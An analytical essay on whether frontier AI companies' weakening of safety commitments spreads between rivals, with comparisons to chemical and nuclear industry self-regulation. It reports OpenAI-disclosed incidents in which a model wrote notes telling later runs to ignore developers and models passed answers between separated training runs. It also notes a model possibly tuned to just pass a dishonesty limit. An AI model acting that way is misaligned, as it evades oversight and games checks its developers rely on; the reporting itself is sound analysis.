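| 18 July 2025 | Meta refuses the EU code | 26 companies were among the first signatories, and xAI signed one chapter | Each company's opinion of the EU's rules |
| 28 August 2025 | xAI releases a coding model that breaks its own limit on dishonesty | No similar case is on record | Few rivals had a numerical limit to break |
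| Late 2025 | Anthropic writes a separate, thinner framework for California's law | OpenAI published a separate legal framework in May 2026 | The law gave both companies the same incentive |
| Early February 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that critics say its framework required | Google released an updated Deep Think days later without a new card | Competition |
| 12 February 2026 | Google releases the updated Deep Think | Anthropic rewrote its policy 12 days later | Competition |
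| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic drops its pledge to pause | Meta dropped its promise to stop development at critical risk in April, but OpenAI paused some training in August and September | Competition, and little prospect of federal rules |
| 8 April 2026 | Meta allows itself to keep developing a model at critical risk | OpenAI kept its rule requiring a halt at that level | Competition |
| 30 June 2026 | xAI drops its last numerical limits | No similar case is on record | A legal incentive to write vaguely |

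Deep Think is a mode in which Google's Gemini models reason for longer. According to Gallagher, the February update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, versus 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google had promised new evaluations for any update that brought "a material increase in performance". Google first told The Midas Project that its tests of Gemini 3 Pro covered the update, then added that it had run further tests and found the model safe to launch. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on the new model, which would mean people used a frontier model for seven days before it had a card.

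The missing system cards of 2025 are weak evidence that one company's lapse leads to another's. Google's lapse came before OpenAI's and xAI's, but OpenAI had already published its safety report on deep research 22 days late that February, before Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro. The companies' explanations don't suggest that they were following one another either. Google called its model experimental, OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model, and xAI gave no reason. Google's and OpenAI's excuses didn't depend on whether their rivals had published on time.

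The events of February 2026 are better evidence of a common pressure than of one departure leading to another. Within about three weeks, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each did something that critics called a departure. Anthropic can hardly have written a new policy, with a roadmap and a new system of reports, in response to two product launches that same month. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, said the old policy had itself created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. The pressure came from what Anthropic stood to lose by slowing down, and it would have existed even if no rival had broken a promise.

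Imitation is more plausible for the legal frameworks. Anthropic was the first to keep its voluntary policy separate from the document it wrote for California's SB 53, and OpenAI did the same about five months later. Gallagher warned that if the most safety-conscious company used the law to minimise its commitments, "the rest of the industry will follow". OpenAI could see from Anthropic's example that the arrangement was possible and had done Anthropic little harm. But a competent lawyer at any company might have thought of it independently, and OpenAI also needed a public summary for the EU code.

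Meta's change in April 2026 also fits the claim. It came six weeks after Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause, and Williams and Freund had warned that other companies might weaken their own commitments in response, particularly those about pausing. But Meta did not follow Anthropic in every respect, since it also promised more detailed reports and added loss of control to the dangers it covers. Nobody outside Meta knows whether it would have kept its old rule if Anthropic had kept its pledge.

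Meta's refusal to sign the EU code is the clearest case of a prominent departure that other companies did not follow. Google and Mistral signed despite their reservations, and even xAI accepted the safety chapter. The legal advantage of signing may have mattered more to these companies than Meta's refusal.

### Rivals in general and rivals by name

Companies talk about their rivals in general, and none in the table appears to have publicly defended its departure by pointing to a particular rival's lapse. Google's February 2025 framework made some safeguards depend on what other developers adopted. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that the company couldn't make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead", but he did not say which competitors had abandoned which safeguards.

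The difference matters because others can disprove a false accusation against a named company. If Anthropic had written that it was lowering a safeguard because xAI lacked one, xAI could have shown that it had the safeguard, or promised to add it. Rivals can't answer "Competitors are blazing ahead" in either way. This general complaint also fits either explanation of the departures, since a company would make it whether its rivals had broken their promises or were only growing fast.

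OpenAI's competitor clause is stricter on this point because it applies only to a particular rival's model. It is the only written rule that would allow a developer to do less because a particular rival had lapsed, and OpenAI is not known to have used it.

A company's silence about a competitor's lapse is only limited evidence that the lapse didn't influence it. Few companies would want to admit that they dropped a safeguard because xAI had got away with not having one, and the staff who made the decision might not know how much the example influenced them. But a company facing hostile questions has an obvious reason to mention a competitor's bad record. OpenAI could have responded to questions about GPT-4.1 by mentioning Google's three-week delay, but it didn't. This suggests either that Google's lapse had little to do with OpenAI's decision or that OpenAI didn't expect the excuse to persuade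 anyone. The second explanation would mean that the convention was still fairly strong.

### When companies did more

Critics of Grok 4 restated the convention that xAI had broken, and xAI published a card within six weeks. The delays for its later cards shrank from 28 days to six and then to none. xAI also seems to have taken its limit on dishonesty more seriously after AI Lab Watch caught it releasing a model with a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. According to Gallagher, Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%, just inside the limit of 50%. A score so close to the limit may mean that xAI tuned the model to pass, which it would not have done if it thought the rule no longer applied.

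The Grok 4 card came out more than four months before California's law took effect, so that law can't explain its publication. The EU's duties, however, had just begun. The faster publication in 2026 is harder to attribute to criticism, because the largest developers had a legal deadline by then.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also introduced practices that other companies could copy. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six incidents of model misbehavior and set itself deadlines for reporting future ones (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). In one incident, an unreleased model in the Astra family wrote summaries of earlier work that included instructions to ignore its developers' messages. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. In another, models used an internal software store to pass answers between training runs that were supposed to be separate.

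Under the new procedure, any OpenAI employee can flag a suspected incident, and safety staff assign it to one of three tracks. OpenAI will publicly report a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, or within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, usually those involving other organisations, will take longer. An employee who thinks an incident should be public but is overruled can appeal to senior leaders.

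California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and those reports are confidential. Of OpenAI's deadlines, only the six-day one is shorter, because 12 business days come to at least 16 calendar days. The main advantage of OpenAI's procedure is that the reports are public and cover misbehaviour that injures nobody. But OpenAI decides which track a case belongs on, and it can delay publishing the details for security or legal reasons. The earliest of the six incidents happened the previous October, about 11 months before OpenAI disclosed it. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, said the company was acting because there was "no industry wide framework with explicit disclosure standards" and hoped its procedure would inform one. No rival has announced matching deadlines, although the companies that signed the Paris Call agreed to share warnings about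 serious incidents.

Anthropic's Risk Reports are the other obvious practice for rivals to copy. Williams and Freund wrote in early 2026 that no other frontier company explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. They also noted that the contents overlap with the risk summaries that developers must already give California every quarter and with the reports that signers of the EU code give the AI Office. A rival could therefore start from material it already gives regulators, though it would have to be willing to make that material public.

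OpenAI has moved in a similar direction with safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that an activity is safe enough. In September, OpenAI said that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, though it called full safety cases a goal to work towards. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. OpenAI did not present this as a response to Anthropic, and its own accidents that summer are enough to explain it.

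Companies have also slowed development after weakening their written commitments. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. On 30 November, nine months after Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve security and alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*.

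These delays are short, and the companies chose the timing and the explanation. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic would otherwise have been ready to start in November. Even so, the delays are evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that each weakened promise leads directly to weaker conduct across the industry. A series of alarming incidents happened in between, and these seem to have influenced OpenAI's conduct in 2026 more than anything in a rival's policy.

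### Chemical companies and Responsible Care

Older industries have longer records of self-regulation. In October 1989, the US Chemical Manufacturers Association began a programme called Responsible Care. Its members were trying to recover from the 1984 accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and most people did not distinguish one company from another.

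Every member of the association had to adopt the programme, which contained ten principles and more than 100 management practices. But the codes required procedures and set no targets for cutting pollution. Each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress once a year. The association did not require outside verification and had never expelled a member for falling short. One board member called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Much of this also applies to the AI frameworks, in which companies choose their own thresholds and judge whether they have met them.

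King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, examined whether members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program, reduced their pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used emissions reports that US law required, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Because some chemicals are far more dangerous per pound than others, they gave more weight to chemicals for which a smaller spill triggers emergency rules. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much.

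They then had to separate dirty plants from plants that were merely large. For each year and each branch of the industry, they estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit:

relative emissions = actual emissions − emissions predicted from the plant's size and branch of industry

A positive score meant a plant was dirtier than comparable ones. King and Lenox averaged these scores across each company's plants, giving larger plants more weight, and tracked how the averages changed from year to year.

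Members started out dirtier than comparable companies, and in the main analysis they improved more slowly than non-members. A stricter analysis, which compared each company with itself over time, found no significant difference. But that method can detect an effect only from companies that joined or left during the period, so there was little relevant data. King and Lenox were therefore more confident that membership did not speed up improvement than that it slowed it down.

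The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. After 1990, non-members improved faster than before, while members kept roughly their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it. Members could use their membership as a kind of insurance, because after an accident they could say they had followed accepted practice.

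King and Lenox found that companies that joined or left Responsible Care after 1990 resembled the existing members. If poor performers had been dragging down the standard, clean companies might have left to protect their reputations and dirty ones might have rushed to join. The program stayed in place for years without making its members improve any faster, which may be a more realistic danger for the AI commitments than a sudden collapse.

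By 2002 the industry had replaced the programme's old codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme "with third-party verification", according to The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King later wrote, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, that a federal government report credited his research with Lenox with directly helping the programme. So published evidence that companies were not living up to a convention helped to strengthen it, despite the risk of lowering expectations.

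### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

The American nuclear industry had more success. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, the companies that ran reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to raise safety standards. Rees, drawing on well over 100 interviews in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), found that safety practices before the accident had been appalling and that the institute became a powerful force for improving them.

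The title of his book describes the operators' position. A serious accident at any plant could turn the public and the government against every plant, so careful operators had a strong reason to care what careless ones did. In that situation, one company's departure gives the others a motive to force it to comply again, and they gain nothing by copying it.

Chemical companies also shared a reputation, so that can't be the whole explanation. King and Lenox point to several other differences. The nuclear industry had fewer companies, and government regulation limited competition between them. It also had the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Operators knew that if they ignored their peers, the institute might turn to the commission. The institute twice chose to reveal its own assessment of a plant to the commission, which could then inspect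 the plant itself. In one case, the commission ordered a shutdown.

King and Lenox cautiously conclude that self-regulation may need "informed outsiders" to administer penalties. Insiders are poorly placed to punish one another, partly because competition law restricts what an association can do to its members. The outsiders could be a regulator, independent certifiers, journalists or campaign groups, as long as they can find out what companies are really doing.

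### Which conditions hold in AI

| Condition | Chemical programme in the 1990s | Nuclear institute | Frontier AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few companies | No, about 180 members | Yes | Yes |
| One company's failure harms the rest | Yes, through public opinion | Yes | Partly |
| Weak competition between members | No | Yes | No |
| Informed outsiders | No outside checks of the codes, but emissions reports required by law | Yes | In a few areas |
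| Penalties for falling short | None used | Yes, through the regulator | Some, but little used |

Frontier AI resembles the nuclear industry mainly in having few companies. In most other ways it is closer to the chemical industry, though its risks are harder to measure. King and Lenox could measure emissions because the law required every large plant to report them in the same form. Nobody has a comparable figure for the danger posed by each company's models, so a similar study of AI frameworks would be very difficult.

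Whether one AI company's failure hurts the others depends on what goes wrong. When Grok praised Hitler, xAI was embarrassed and its rivals looked better by comparison. California sued only OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, observes that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, and there are signs of this in AI too. OpenAI argued that its own incidents showed why the whole industry needed stronger standards. A model that helped someone kill thousands of people would almost certainly bring strict rules for every developer. AI companies therefore depend on each other to prevent catastrophes, but most lapses are less serious, and in those cases the companies are ordinary competitors.

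Competition is the biggest difference from nuclear power. A frontier developer that slows down can lose customers and staff to a rival within months, so Anthropic's argument depends heavily on what a developer gains or loses by holding back. AI regulators are also much weaker than the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The EU's enforcement powers are only months old, and California's fines are small for companies of this size. The US government's order against two Anthropic models in June followed no published standard, so other developers could not learn from it which safety practices would protect them.

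These differences suggest that promises to hold back dangerous models are more at risk than the practice of publishing system cards. A missing system card is easy to notice, takes little effort to avoid and now breaks the law in California, so one company's lapse is unlikely to end the practice. A promise to hold back a dangerous model is expensive to keep, and outsiders can seldom tell when it applies. A company that suspects its rivals of breaking such a promise may be unable to check, and under competitive pressure it is likely to assume that they have.

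### The proposal for shared limits

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people, may exceed human ability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they present these limits as part of keeping people in charge of AI. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's abilities grew, and a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they argue that the rules must be shared so that careful companies are not left behind, and say that OpenAI's September pause came "at a real competitive cost".

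They suggest perplexity as the yardstick. It measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. If a model always gives the correct next word a probability of one half, its perplexity is 2, as though it were choosing between two equally likely words. If the probability is always one quarter, its perplexity is 4. Researchers often use the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which would be about 0.69 in the first case and 1.39 in the second. Companies measure it after pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text.

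OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed the idea on 22 November and published the company's figures. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) acknowledged that this gave competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's progress but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent, linking there to an essay by Amodei about pacing the frontier. On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) praised Pachocki's contribution in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and published Anthropic's loss curve, "responding in kind". None of the departures in 2025 and 2026 led another company to follow so openly.

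Published figures of this kind could help with the problem that Bicchieri and Xiao's experiment raises, because companies would have evidence of what their rivals were doing. But the evidence has to be trustworthy. Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. Without checks or penalties, the agreement would have the same weakness as Responsible Care.

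Kaplan welcomed the aim and offered to work on shared measures, but he had three objections to basing a limit on loss. Loss misses much of what makes a model capable, companies could easily game the limit, and the limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Loss does not measure anything a model learns at that stage, so a company could stay within the limit while its models kept getting better at writing code or at research.

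In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates the size of this gap by comparing open reasoning models built on base models with the same perplexity. Their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, still rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models overall (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). On this estimate, a cap on perplexity would slow progress by about half at most. Ivanov is not sure that the figure applies to the leading companies' private models, especially if a cap left later training as one of the few ways to improve them. Companies would then have a strong reason to spend more on reinforcement learning, as Kaplan fears, and progress under the cap could be faster than the estimate suggests.
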